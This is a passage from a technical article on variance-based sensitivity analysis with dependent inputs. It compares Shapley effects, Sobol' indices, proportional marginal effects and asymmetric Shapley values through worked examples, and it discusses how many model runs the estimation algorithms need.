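| X3 | 0.245 |
| X1, X2 | 0.745 |
| X1, X3 | 0.5 |
| X2, X3 | 0.745 |
| X1, X2, X3 | 1 |

From these seven numbers an analyst can read what X3 adds in each of the six orders. In the two orders where it comes first, it adds 0.245. After X1 alone it adds nothing, since the product X2·X3 averages to zero as long as X2 is unknown. After X2 alone it adds 0.745, and in the two orders where it comes last it adds 0.255. The effect is (2·0.245 + 0 + 0.745 + 2·0.255)/6 = 0.291. The same calculation for the other inputs gives:

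| Input | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.418 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.291 |
| X3 | 0.245 | 0.255 | 0.291 |
| Sum | 0.745 | 1.01 | 1 |

The Shapley effect of X3 is larger than both of its Sobol' indices. The first-order index, 0.245, is the gain from adding X3 first, and the total index, 0.255, is the gain from adding it last. Neither includes the gain of 0.745 from adding X3 after X2 but before X1, when X3 both completes the product and gives information about X1. Someone who saw only the two indices would probably conclude that X3 had a modest effect and hardly interacted with anything.

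With all three standard deviations equal to 1, the Shapley effect of X3 is (3 + ρ²)/12, its first-order index is ρ²/2 and its total index is (1 − ρ²)/2. The Shapley effect exceeds both indices only when ρ² is between 3/7 and 3/5, which means |ρ| is between about 0.655 and 0.775. Otherwise it lies between them, with the total index larger for weaker correlations and the first-order index larger for stronger ones.

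X2 and X3 have equal effects in the table and at every other value of ρ, but they are not interchangeable. Knowing X3 alone is worth 0.245 more than knowing X2 alone. Once the analyst knows X1, which gives information about X3, learning X2 is worth 0.245 more than learning X3. The two differences cancel in the average.

For some model structures, each input's Shapley effect still lies between its first-order and total Sobol indices. Iooss and Prieur show this for Y = g(X1, X2) + h(X3), where X3 is independent of X1 and X2. All three measures are equal for X3. The problem then reduces to X1 and X2, and each one's effect is the midpoint of its two indices when measured relative to the variance of g(X1, X2).

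### Linear models with normal inputs

For most models, Shapley effects have to come from simulation. The exception that matters most in practice is a linear model, Y = β0 + β1·X1 + … + βd·Xd, whose inputs are jointly normal. Owen and Prieur proved that, provided no input is an exact linear combination of the others,

Sh_j = (1/d) Σ [1 / C(d−1, |u|)] · Cov(X_j, R_u | X_u)² / [Var(X_j | X_u) · Var(Y)]

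The sum runs over all sets u that do not contain j, C(d−1, |u|) is the number of such sets with |u| members, and R_u is the sum of β_k·X_k over the inputs outside u. The squared covariance divided by Var(X_j | X_u) is the variance of R_u that X_j explains once the inputs in u are known. For normal inputs, these conditional variances and covariances do not depend on the values in X_u, so an analyst can compute every term from the coefficients and the covariance matrix without running the model.

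In the two-input example, the term for X1 when u is empty is Cov(X1, X1 + X2)²/Var(X1) = 2²/1 = 4. When u = {X2}, only X1 is unknown, and the term is 0.75²/0.75 = 0.75. The calculation at the start of this section averaged these two gains.

For Y = X1 + X2 the formula reduces to

Var(Y)·Sh_1 = σ1² + ρσ1σ2 + (ρ²/2)·(σ2² − σ1²)

Each input gets its own variance and half of the covariance term 2ρσ1σ2. The last term moves ρ²/2 times the difference between the two variances from the more uncertain input to the less uncertain one. In the example, this moves (0.25/2)·3 = 0.375 from X2 to X1, so X1 gets 1 + 1 + 0.375 = 2.375 and X2 gets 4 + 1 − 0.375 = 4.625.

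The results for other correlations, with the same standard deviations of 1 and 2, are:

| Correlation | First-order index of X1 | Total index of X1 | Shapley effect of X1 | Shapley effect of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.107 | 0.339 | 0.661 |
| 0.9 | 0.912 | 0.022 | 0.467 | 0.533 |
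| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Owen and Prieur write that in the linear normal case the share moves steadily towards one half as the size of the correlation grows. In the table, this holds for positive correlations. As the correlation becomes more negative, however, the share of X1 first falls to a minimum of 0.125 at −0.5 and then rises to one half. At −0.8 it equals its value for independent inputs, although the output variance is 1.8 rather than 5. An unchanged share therefore does not show that the correlation has no effect on the output.

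The two-input formula holds whenever the conditional mean of each input is a linear function of the other. Normal inputs meet this condition, and so do some uniform inputs that Owen and Prieur examine. With other distributions, the same correlation can give slightly different shares. For example, suppose Y = 2·X1 + X2, where each input has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.25. The effect of X1 is 0.734 if the inputs are normal and 0.729 if they are exponential and linked by the copula that Owen and Prieur use.

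In a nonlinear model, correlation can move the effects of two inputs further apart. Owen and Prieur also derive the Shapley effects for Y = exp(β1·X1 + β2·X2) with standard normal inputs. With β1 = 2 and β2 = 1, the effect of X1 is 0.68 when the inputs are independent. It rises to 0.74 at a correlation of 0.7, then drops quickly to 0.5 as the correlation approaches one.

Owen and Prieur suggest also using the linear formula to find which coefficient's uncertainty contributes most to the uncertainty of a prediction from a statistical fit. The formula suits this problem because the prediction is linear in the coefficients, and their errors, which may be correlated, are often close to normal. They caution that the coefficient that contributes most may not belong to the most important variable, since a variable can be very important while its coefficient is known precisely.

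### Properties that hold for any dependence

Shapley effects are never negative, because each one is an average of gains and no gain is negative. They sum to one, because in any single order the gains add up to the worth of the full set. Neither argument requires independent inputs or any condition on their joint density. The output must be a number with finite, nonzero variance, but an input can be a category, a curve or an image.

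Shapley effects also work when some combinations of inputs are impossible. Owen and Prieur give the example of predicting a sea turtle's weight from whether it is carrying eggs and whether it is male, which cannot both be true. Suppose the three possible kinds of turtle are equally common and that, compared with a female without eggs, carrying eggs adds one unit of weight and being male adds two. The effects are 0.125 for eggs and 0.875 for sex. These match the row for a correlation of −0.5 in the table above, because the two inputs have that correlation and their contributions have the same ratio of standard deviations as in the table.

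Replacing an input with an invertible function of itself leaves all the Shapley effects unchanged. Knowing the logarithm of a positive quantity is the same as knowing the quantity, so every set of inputs explains as much of the variance as before. An analyst can describe radioactive decay by its rate or its half-life and get the same effects.

If two inputs determine each other, their effects are equal. In the model Y = 10⁶·X1 + X2 with X1 = 10⁶·X2, each input has an effect of 0.5, since either one is enough to compute Y. An input that the model never uses can also have a positive effect if it is correlated with one that the model does use.

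### Shapley effects and SHAP values

Many readers will know Shapley's rule from machine learning, where Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP values (Shapley additive explanations) in 2017. SHAP values explain a single prediction, whereas Shapley effects divide the variance of all the outputs. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) traces both uses through earlier work, including Štrumbelj and Kononenko's application of the rule to single predictions before Lundberg and Lee.

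The difference is in the worth function. For a single prediction, the worth of a set of inputs is the expected output with those inputs fixed at their actual values, minus the overall mean. The resulting values are in the units of the output, add up to the prediction minus the mean, and can be negative. Borgonovo and colleagues distinguish two versions. One averages the remaining inputs over their conditional distribution given the fixed values, and the other averages them over their ordinary distribution, as if they were independent of the fixed ones. They place Lundberg and Lee's method in the second group. The versions agree when the inputs are independent.

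In the two-input example, Y = −1 at the point X1 = 1, X2 = −2, and the mean of Y is 0. With the ordinary distribution, the Shapley values at this point are 1 for X1 and −2 for X2. With the conditional distribution, they are 1.75 and −2.75, because X1 = 1 raises the expected value of X2 and X2 = −2 lowers the expected value of X1. Both pairs add up to −1. The Shapley effects, 0.339 and 0.661, depend only on the model and its input distribution, so they are the same at every point.

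To get the Shapley effects by averaging single-prediction values over all points, the square has to go in the worth function. If the worth of a set is the squared difference between the conditional expectation and the mean, its average over all points is the variance explained by that set. By additivity, the average of the Shapley values from this squared worth is then the Shapley effect before division by Var(Y). Borgonovo and colleagues attribute this result to Mase and colleagues in 2020 and note that it holds for dependent inputs. Squaring the single-prediction values afterwards and averaging them does not give the Shapley effects. For the conditional version in this example, those averages are 1.94 for X1 and 4.19 for X2, which sum to 6.125 instead of the output variance of 7.

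They recommend looking at the squared values point by point before averaging, since an input may matter a lot in one region and little elsewhere. In an insurance pricing model, for example, the features that drive one policyholder's premium can differ from those that explain most of the variation across the whole portfolio. The single-point values can be negative, even though their average cannot. At the point above, the squared worths are 4 for X1, 6.25 for X2 and 1 for the two together, so the single-point values are −0.625 for X1 and 1.625 for X2.

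## Which decisions can a Shapley ranking support?

The four aims of sensitivity analysis all concern how a step the analyst might take, such as measuring an input or replacing it with a constant, affects the output variance. A Shapley effect averages over many such steps, so for most decisions another index is more exact.

### Choosing an input to measure

For factor prioritisation, the analyst needs the expected reduction in output variance from learning one input alone. The law of total variance gives it directly:

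Var(Y) − E[Var(Y | X_i)] = Var(E[Y | X_i]) = S_i·Var(Y)

This holds for any joint distribution, so the first-order index is the right measure whether or not X_i is correlated with other inputs. Iooss and Prieur write that analysts cannot use the Sobol' indices directly for this aim when inputs are dependent, because the variance no longer splits into separate shares. That is a problem for adding up the indices, but the expected variance reduction from one measurement does not depend on the split.

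In the running example, Y = X1 + X2 with standard deviations 1 and 2 and correlation 0.5, learning X1 removes 4 of the 7 units of variance on average. Its Shapley effect corresponds to 2.375 units, but no single measurement reduces the variance by that amount.

With only two inputs, Shapley effects and first-order indices always give the same ranking, because the gap between the two Shapley effects equals the gap between the two first-order indices. With three inputs the rankings can disagree. Take Y = X1 + X2·X3 with independent normal inputs of mean zero, where X2 and X3 have variance 1 and X1 has variance 0.4. The Shapley effects are 0.286 for X1 and 0.357 each for X2 and X3, so X1 ranks last, even though measuring X1 removes 28.6% of the variance of Y on average and measuring X2 or X3 alone removes none.

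An analyst with money for two studies should compare the closed indices of pairs. Here the best pair is X2 and X3, which removes 71.4% of the variance even though it excludes the best single input. Closed indices also suit variance cutting, where the analyst needs the smallest set of inputs that explains enough of the variance. Adding up Shapley effects can overstate or understate the variance removed. For X1 and X2 they sum to 0.643, but learning both inputs removes only 28.6%. In the running example, learning X2 alone removes 89.3% of the variance, although its Shapley effect is 0.661.

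### Choosing an input to fix

When inputs are correlated, "fixing" an input can mean different things. In the running example, the analyst could do any of the following with X1:

- Fix X1 at a value and draw X2 from its distribution given that value. The output variance falls by 4 on average, from 7 to 3.
- Put a constant in place of X1 and leave the distribution of X2 alone. The variance falls by 3.
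- Drop X1 and replace it with its best forecast from X2, which is 0.25·X2. The variance falls by 0.75.

Dividing the first reduction by 7 gives the first-order index of X1, and dividing the last by 7 gives its total index. Iooss and Prieur define fixing in the first way. They claim that an input with a Shapley effect close to zero contributes little to the output variance, either by interaction or by dependence, so the analyst can fix it.

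A Shapley effect is an average of non-negative gains, so it is exactly zero only if every gain is zero, including the gains from adding the input first and last, which are its first-order and total indices. If the inputs can also take every combination of values, the output does not depend on this input, so a constant can replace it.

A Shapley effect near zero does not guarantee a total index near zero. The total index is the input's contribution in the last position, which has weight 1/d when there are d inputs, so it can be as large as d times the Shapley effect. With 11 inputs, a Shapley effect of 0.02 is compatible with a total index of 0.22. The extreme case is an input that acts only through an interaction of all 11 inputs. This is unusual, but an analyst who wants to fix an input should look at its total index too.

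Iooss and Prieur tested their claim on a simulation of the ultrasonic inspection of a weld. Its 11 inputs are four elastic coefficients and seven correlated grain orientations. Three of the coefficients each had a Shapley effect below 3%. Setting all three to their means lowered the output variance by 5.3%, close to the sum of their effects, roughly 6%. These coefficients were independent of one another and of all the other inputs, so the test supports the method for independent inputs but provides little evidence about fixing correlated ones.

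### An input that the model never uses

A small Shapley effect may justify fixing an input, but a large one does not show that the model depends on it. In the earlier model Y = X1, X1 and the exogenous input X2 are standard normal with correlation r. The Shapley effect of X2 is r²/2, the midpoint between its first-order index, r², and its total index, zero. At r = 0.9 this is 0.405, which leaves 0.595 for X1. As r approaches one, the effect of X2 approaches one half, although the model does not use X2. This behaviour is nicknamed "Shapley's joke", and Herin and colleagues consider it the main drawback of Shapley effects for factor fixing. In a 2022 conference presentation of the same work, *Proportional marginal effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues call the method's support for factor fixing "partial".

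Much of the disagreement is about what it means to fix an input. If the analyst fixes X2 and updates X1 accordingly, the output variance drops from 1 to 0.19, so an effect of 0.405 correctly indicates that fixing X2 matters. If the analyst replaces X2 with a constant and leaves X1 alone, the output doesn't change, and the effect is misleading. People usually fix inputs to simplify a model or to avoid collecting data. They don't know the true value of X2, so they have no basis for updating X1 to match an arbitrary constant. For that purpose, the objection of Herin and colleagues seems right.

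The total index, by contrast, identifies the unused input. Together with the first-order index of 0.81, it shows that X2 is informative only through its correlation with X1. An analyst who wants to fix several inputs needs the total index of the whole set, because two exact copies each have a total index of zero, but fixing both can remove all of the output variance.

### Proportional marginal effects

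Total indices cannot divide the variance among the inputs, so Herin and colleagues designed the proportional marginal effects (PME), which add up to one and still assign zero to exogenous inputs. The idea comes from linear regression, where Feldman proposed a variant of the LMG measure that assigns zero to a predictor whose coefficient is zero.

1. Replace the worth of each set with its total index. Game theorists call this the dual game. The switch makes no difference to Shapley effects, but it does to proportional shares. The dual is the better choice here because a set has a total index of zero exactly when the other inputs determine the output. A closed index of zero is no such guarantee, as X2 in Y = X1 + X2·X3 shows.
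2. Weight the orders unequally. As an order unfolds, it builds up a growing series of sets. The weight of the order is proportional to one divided by the product of the worths of those sets, so orders that begin with low-worth inputs count for more.
3. Average each input's gains using these weights.

In the running example, the total indices are 0.107 for X1 and 0.429 for X2. The weight of the order that starts with X1 is proportional to 1/0.107 = 9.33, and the weight of the order that starts with X2 is proportional to 1/0.429 = 2.33. Scaled to sum to one, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

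| Order | Weight | Gain of X1 | Gain of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.893 |
| X2, X1 | 0.2 | 0.571 | 0.429 |
| Weighted average | | 0.2 | 0.8 |

For two inputs, PME_1 = T1/(T1 + T2), or 0.107/0.536 = 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for X2. X1 and X2 would have the same shares if they were independent. In a sum of two normal inputs, correlation multiplies both independent-case total indices by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The PME of X1 is therefore 0.2 at every correlation strictly between −1 and 1, while its Shapley effect ranges from 0.125 to nearly 0.5.

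The weights in step 2 are undefined if any set has a worth of zero, because they divide by it. Herin and colleagues replace each zero with a small positive number and take the limit as that number shrinks to zero. Only the orders that start with the longest run of zero-worth inputs then keep any weight. For Y = X1 with r = 0.9, X2 is worth 0 and X1 is worth 0.19, so all the weight goes to the order X2, X1, in which X2 gains 0 and X1 gains 1.

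The same reasoning explains their zero-share proposition. If no input is an exact function of the others, the largest set of inputs that the model can do without has a total index of zero, and no other set of that size or larger does. The surviving orders all begin with the members of this set, which add nothing to the total index as they join. Every input in the set therefore has a PME of zero, and all other inputs have a positive PME.

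### What PME gives up

PME does not count the information that an input carries only through correlation. If Y = X1 and the correlation between X1 and X2 is 0.9, measuring X2 would remove 81% of the variance of Y, but the PME of X2 is zero. PME also divides interactions differently from Shapley effects. For Y = X1 + X1·X2 with independent standard normal inputs, the interaction accounts for half the variance. Shapley effects split the interaction equally, giving 0.75 for X1 and 0.25 for X2, while the PME values are 0.667 and 0.333.

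The method is also fragile when inputs are very strongly correlated, because it then depends on ratios of total indices that are all close to zero. In the model Y = X1 with r = 0.99, the total index of X1 is only 0.02. If sampling error turned the total index of X2 from 0 into 0.01, the unused input would get a PME of about one third. The finite-sample behaviour of the estimator was still an open question in the presentation by Herin and colleagues. The PME can also jump when one input exactly duplicates another. In the running example, the PME of X1 stays at 0.2 as the correlation rises towards one, but at a correlation of exactly one both total indices are zero and the extended formula gives each input 0.5.

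In return, PME separates correlated inputs more sharply. Herin and colleagues apply both methods to a model of a robot arm with four segments, whose output is the distance from the shoulder to the end of the arm. The four angles have a Gaussian copula with correlation 0.95, and each segment is shorter than the one before it. The Shapley effects of the angles lie between 6% and 10%, while their PME range from 5% to 15%, and the second angle moves above the length of the second segment in the ranking. They prefer the sharper ranking, particularly for screening out inputs, but say that their tests are too limited for general conclusions. A sharper ranking is not necessarily more accurate, because learning either of two almost perfectly correlated inputs is almost equally useful, and the nearly equal Shapley effects reflect that.

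A positive share for an unused input can be useful. A quantity that nobody can measure may have an easily measured proxy, whose first-order index gives the fraction of output variance that measuring the proxy would remove on average. Herin and colleagues recommend Shapley effects for exploring a model because they cover every input that might affect the output, even if only through correlation. A positive share can also help in judging fairness. Ruess proposes calling a lending rule fair with respect to gender if gender explains a negligible part of the variance in its decisions. A rule that doesn't use gender but relies on correlated features would have a PME of zero for gender, however much its decisions differed between men and women. Its Shapley effect for gender would be positive if gender explained some of the variance.

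### One number for interaction and dependence

A Shapley effect combines what an input does by itself, through interactions and through correlation. Interactions make a pair of inputs worth more than the sum of its members and overlap makes it worth less, so the two can cancel. Consider

Y = X1 + X2 + √6·X1·X2

where both inputs are standard normal with correlation 0.5. The output variance is 10.5, and each input alone explains 5.25. The first-order index, the total index and the Shapley effect of each input are all 0.5, exactly as they would be for a plain sum of two independent inputs.

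Repeating the analysis with independent inputs removes the effect of correlation and leaves only interactions. In this example the variance becomes 8, of which the interaction accounts for 6, or 75%. This requires extra runs, and the model may not run on some of the recombined inputs. The structural and correlative contributions of Il Idrissi and colleagues separate the two sources without changing the input distribution, but they are harder to compute.

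Shapley-Owen effects offer a partial remedy. They extend the Shapley effect from single inputs to sets of inputs. For a pair, Ruess's formula reduces to the average of

c(v ∪ {1,2}) − c(v ∪ {1}) − c(v ∪ {2}) + c(v)

over sets v of the other inputs, where every size of v has the same total weight. This is the gain from learning the two inputs together beyond the gains from learning each separately. A positive value means that they reinforce each other, and a negative value means that they overlap.

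For Y = X1 + X2·X3 with a correlation of 0.7 between X1 and X3, the Shapley effects of X2 and X3 were both 0.291. The Shapley-Owen effects of the pairs are:

| Pair | v empty | v = the third input | Shapley-Owen effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.123 |
| X1, X3 | −0.245 | −0.49 | −0.368 |
| X2, X3 | 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.378 |

X3 overlaps with X1 and reinforces X2, which cannot be inferred from its single effect of 0.291. But when interaction and overlap occur within the same pair, the Shapley-Owen effect measures only their net amount, which is zero in the √6 example above.

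### Near-duplicate inputs

Adding a copy of an input to the list changes the Shapley effects even though the model and its output stay the same. Suppose Y = X1 + X2, where X1 and X2 are independent and have variances 2 and 1. Their Shapley effects are 0.667 and 0.333. If the list contains three identical copies of X1, each copy has an effect of 0.222, and X2 ranks first because its effect is still 0.333. Measuring any one copy would still remove twice as much of the variance of Y as measuring X2.

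Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) make this a central objection to Shapley values in regression in *Feature Importance*. They compare Shapley values with LOCO ("leave out covariates"), the loss in predictive accuracy from omitting a variable, which equals the total index before division by the output variance. If Y depends on one variable with coefficient β, and the data contain d perfect copies of it with variance 1, each copy gets a Shapley value of β²/d, which is close to zero when d is large. LOCO is zero for all of them. In another case, X1 has no effect but is a perfect copy of d − 1 variables that each have coefficient γ. The reported Shapley value of γ²d² for X1 cannot be right, since it exceeds the total explained variance of γ²(d − 1)². An equal split gives X1 γ²(d − 1)²/d, which is still large for a variable with no effect.

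Verdinelli and Wasserman also question the axioms. They see no reason why a variable's importance should depend on submodels that predict badly, or why importances should add up when variables interact. They ask, "What does a Shapley value of 7.2 mean?" In sensitivity analysis, each submodel at least has a natural meaning as a state of knowledge the analyst might be in. Anyone who wants to divide a total needs additivity, and LOCO does not provide it, as *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models (2024)* points out for dependent variables. But their question about interpretation is fair, because an effect twice as large does not mean that measuring the input is twice as useful.

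They recommend a version of LOCO divided by the part of the input's variance that the other inputs cannot predict. In a linear model, this equals the input's squared coefficient. It suits their purpose, but it would be a poor choice for sensitivity analysis. In the running example, both inputs would score 1 because both coefficients are 1, even though X2 is twice as uncertain as X1.

They also consider a decorrelated LOCO, the value that LOCO would take if the input were independent of the rest. Estimating it from data requires predictions for combinations of input values that are rare in the data, and in one of their simulations this made the estimate much too small. An analyst who has a simulation model can run it at those combinations, unless they are impossible.

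In practice, duplicates can be treated as one player. Grouping the three copies gives them a combined effect of 0.667 and returns X2's effect to 0.333. A group's effect isn't always the sum of its members' effects. In the three-input example with correlation 0.7, the effects of X1 and X2 sum to 0.709, but their effect as a group is 0.75. When it is unclear which variables belong in a group, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one variable, repeatedly adding the variable most correlated with the group, and plotting LOCO as the group grows. A sharp rise shows that the added variables were substitutes for one another.

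### Causal order

Shapley's rule gives equal weight to orders in which a cause comes before its effect and orders in which it comes after. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, argue that this can hide what the analyst knows about cause and effect. If one variable completely determines another, the analyst may want to give all the importance to the cause, but the symmetry axiom forces an equal split. They drop that axiom, keep the other three, and let the analyst weight the orders. Using only orders in which known causes precede their effects favours root causes, while using only orders in which the effects come first favours immediate causes.

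In the running example, if X1 is a cause of X2, the root-cause version gives X1 its first-order index of 0.571 and X2 the remaining 0.429. If X2 is a cause of X1, X1 gets 0.107 and X2 gets 0.893.

Frye and colleagues tested the idea on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before the eight other features, such as education and marital status, so only one in 495 of the possible orders remained. Sex had a small share under the ordinary Shapley rule, but under the asymmetric rule it had the largest, about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. Sex predicts income largely through features that come after it, and the ordinary rule assigns much of its contribution to them. These shares divide accuracy instead of variance, but the same weights work with closed Sobol' indices.

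The drawback is that the analyst must know the causal order, and a wrong one gives wrong shares. A partial order is enough, since the rule gives equal weight to all orders consistent with it. The documentation of the package *shapr (2025)* describes this method and the related causal Shapley values, by Heskes and colleagues. The causal version also requires the analyst to specify which groups of variables are confounded, meaning that they share a cause outside the list. If two inputs are correlated only because of such a cause, neither precedes the other, and the asymmetric rule gives them equal weights unless the analyst adds the cause to the list.

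### Matching questions to indices

The last column of the table gives the values for the running example. For factor mapping, the analyst replaces the output with a yes-or-no variable that records whether the output falls in the region of interest.

| Question | Index | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Which single input should we measure? | First-order index | 0.571 for X1, 0.893 for X2 |
| Which group of inputs would bring the variance below a target? | Closed index of the group | 0.893 for X2 alone, 1 for both |
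| Can we drop an input and predict its role from the others? | Total index, of the whole set if there are several | 0.107 for X1, 0.429 for X2 |
| How much of the variance does each input account for, including what it shares with others? | Shapley effect | 0.339 for X1, 0.661 for X2 |
| How does the variance divide if unused inputs must get zero? | PME | 0.2 for X1, 0.8 for X2 |
| How does the variance divide if X1 is a cause of X2? | Asymmetric Shapley effect | 0.571 for X1, 0.429 for X2 |
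| Do two inputs overlap or reinforce each other? | Shapley-Owen effect of the pair | −0.464 |
| How much do several near-duplicates account for together? | Shapley effect of the group | Not applicable |
| Which inputs drive the output into a particular region? | Target Shapley effect | Depends on the region |

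## How many model runs does an estimate need?

Outside linear models with normal inputs, the worths used to compute a Shapley effect have to be estimated by simulation. This can take many model runs, partly because a model with d inputs has 2^d − 1 non-empty sets of inputs, which is 7 for three inputs, 1,023 for ten and over a million for twenty. The worth of the full set is the output variance, which needs only ordinary runs. Each of the other 2^d − 2 worths requires conditional sampling, in which the analyst holds some inputs at fixed values, draws the rest from their distribution given those values, and runs the model on every draw.

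### Estimating one worth

Explained and remaining variance lead to the same Shapley effects, and remaining variance is easier to estimate. For a set u, it is the variance of Y that is left, on average, when every input outside u is known. An analyst can estimate it as follows:

1. Draw a complete list of input values and keep those of the inputs outside u.
2. Draw the inputs in u again Ni times, each time from their distribution given the kept values, and run the model on each draw.
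3. Compute the sample variance of the Ni outputs, dividing by Ni − 1.
4. Repeat the first three steps No times and average the results.

This takes No·Ni runs, and the estimate is right on average even when Ni is only 2 or 3. The corresponding estimate of explained variance would be the variance of the inner averages, which also includes the noise in those averages. In the running example, X1 explains 4 units of variance and leaves 3 unexplained. With three inner draws, the variance of the averages tends to 4 + 3/3 = 5, which is 25% too high.

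Pick-freeze avoids this bias by multiplying two outputs that share the inputs in u. In *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects*, Broto, Bachoc and Depecker (2018) extended this method to dependent inputs, but found that taking the sample variance over three draws gave better estimates for the same number of runs. For a sum of two independent standard normal inputs, pick-freeze needs more than three times as many runs as the sample variance method to reach the same accuracy.

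### Song, Nelson and Staum's algorithms

Song, Nelson and Staum published two algorithms in 2016 that build on the order formula. Both process one order at a time:

1. Run the model Nv times on ordinary draws to estimate Var(Y).
2. Take an order of the inputs. Estimate the remaining-variance worth of the set that contains only the first input, and record it as that input's gain.
3. Add the next input to the set, estimate the worth of the larger set, and record the increase as the gain of the input just added.
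4. Continue to the last input. The set is then complete, and its worth is the Var(Y) from step 1, so this step needs no new runs.
5. Do the same for other orders, average each input's gains and divide by Var(Y).

Each order requires d − 1 new worths at No·Ni runs each. The exact method goes through all d! orders and costs

Nv + No·Ni·d!·(d − 1)

runs. The random-permutation method draws m orders at random and costs

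Nv + m·No·Ni·(d − 1).

Each step starts from the worth at which the previous step ended. Broto and colleagues point out that reusing it halves the number of worths to estimate.

Song and colleagues recommend Ni = 3 for both methods. For random orders they also recommend No = 1, using the whole budget to increase m, the number of orders. Broto and colleagues give a simpler proof for No = 1. Suppose the budget allows 10,000 repetitions, either as 10,000 orders with one outer draw each or as 1,000 orders with ten. The sampling noise in the worths averages out equally well in both cases, but the differences between orders average out better over 10,000 orders.

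Iooss and Prieur ran both methods on the Ishigami function, a standard test with three inputs:

Y = sin(X1) + 7·sin²(X2) + 0.1·X3⁴·sin(X1)

Each input is uniform between −π and π, and X1 is correlated with X3. With No = 20,000 and Ni = 3, the exact method used 10,000 + 20,000·3·6·2 = 730,000 runs. With m = 120,000 and No = 1, the random-permutation method also used 10,000 + 120,000·3·2 = 730,000 runs. Sampling the orders at random doesn't reduce the number of runs here because there are only six possible orders. The true effects are unknown, so Iooss and Prieur used the agreement between the two methods as a check.

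With eleven inputs there are 39,916,800 orders, so the exact method would need about 1.2 billion runs even with No = 1. For their weld-inspection model, Iooss and Prieur drew 10,000 random orders, 0.025% of the total, which required about 300,000 runs. That was still too many for the original simulation, so they ran a surrogate model instead. The 95% confidence intervals were about 4 percentage points wide.

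The table shows the cost with Ni = 3 and No = 1, not counting the Nv runs for the output variance.

| Inputs | Worths to estimate | Runs for all orders | Runs for 10,000 random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 36 | 60,000 |
| 5 | 30 | 1,440 | 120,000 |
| 10 | 1,022 | 98 million | 270,000 |
| 11 | 2,046 | 1.2 billion | 300,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 570,000 |

The small numbers in the third column are the minimum numbers of model runs, and estimates from so few runs would be very poor. With three inputs, No has to be in the thousands.

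The exact method estimates the worth of every set of inputs accurately enough to give any closed or total Sobol' index. The random-permutation method with No = 1 uses too few runs per set for that, as Iooss and Prieur note, and estimates only the Shapley effects accurately.

### Estimating each set once

The exact method uses most of its runs to estimate the same worths again. With ten inputs, it makes about 33 million estimates of only 1,022 different worths. Broto and colleagues propose estimating each set's worth once and reusing it in every input's effect, with a plus sign if the set contains the input and a minus sign if it does not.

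The remaining choice is how to divide the runs among the sets. Broto and colleagues derive the division that minimises the summed variance of the estimated effects. It depends on how noisy each worth is, which the analyst does not know in advance, so they assume equal noise and simplify. The resulting rule gives every set size the same total number of runs and splits it equally among the sets of that size. With ten inputs and 54,000 runs, at three runs per repetition, each of the nine sizes gets 2,000 repetitions. Each single input then gets 200 repetitions, and each of the 252 sets of five gets 8. Single inputs get more because each one has a large weight in the Shapley formula, while the weight for size five is spread over many sets.

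They tested this on a linear model with ten correlated normal inputs, where the true effects are known, and repeated each estimate 1,000 times with 54,000 runs. The subset procedure was more accurate than random orders, both with three draws and with pick-freeze. With many inputs, however, the subset procedure breaks down. Twenty inputs have 184,756 sets of size ten, and at a budget of 600,000 runs the rule would allot about 10,500 repetitions among them, so most would get none.

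A complete table of worths can also be turned into Shapley effects through the Möbius inverse, the quantity m(T) from the formula Sh_i = Σ m(T)/|T|. The analyst starts with single inputs, where m is the worth itself, and works upwards, subtracting from each set's worth the m-values of all its smaller subsets. For Y = X1 + X2·X3 with a correlation of 0.7 between X1 and X3, the worths given earlier lead to

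| Set | m |
|---|---|
| X1 | 0.5 |
| X2 | 0 |
| X3 | 0.245 |
| X1, X2 | 0.245 |
| X1, X3 | −0.245 |
| X2, X3 | 0.5 |
| X1, X2, X3 | −0.245 |

The effect of X3 is 0.245 − 0.245/2 + 0.5/2 − 0.245/3 = 0.291, as before. This calculation needs no further model runs and gives the same result as the subset formula, including any error from the estimated worths. Its advantage is that the arithmetic grows with 2^d instead of d!. Broto and colleagues report that going through all orders of ten inputs took more than ten minutes, even for a linear model whose worths a formula gives directly. *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (Hirono and Goda, 2026) groups the work of Broto and colleagues with a 2021 algorithm by Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo, as approaches that reduce the variance of the estimates or the computation they need.

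### Goda's estimator

The methods so far estimate two worths separately and then subtract them, so the noise of both ends up in the gain. Goda estimates the difference directly. For independent inputs, each repetition works like this:

1. Draw two independent lists of input values, x and y, and a random order. Run the model on x.
2. Go through the order and replace the values in x by those in y, one input at a time. Run the model after each replacement.
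3. After each run, compute half the squared difference between the new output and the output at x. On average this equals the remaining-variance worth of the inputs replaced so far.
4. Record the change in this quantity as the gain of the input just replaced.

A repetition takes d + 1 runs, so N repetitions take (d + 1)N. The gains in each repetition add up to half the squared difference between the outputs at x and y. The average of this quantity is the output variance, so Var(Y) doesn't need a separate estimate.

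For example, let Y = X1 + X2 with independent inputs, x = (1, −2), y = (0, 1), and X2 first in the order. The outputs at x, (1, 1) and y are −1, 2 and 1. Half the squared differences from the first output are 4.5 and 2, so X2 gains 4.5 and X1 gains 2 − 4.5 = −2.5. A single gain can be negative, but the average over many repetitions approaches the true effect.

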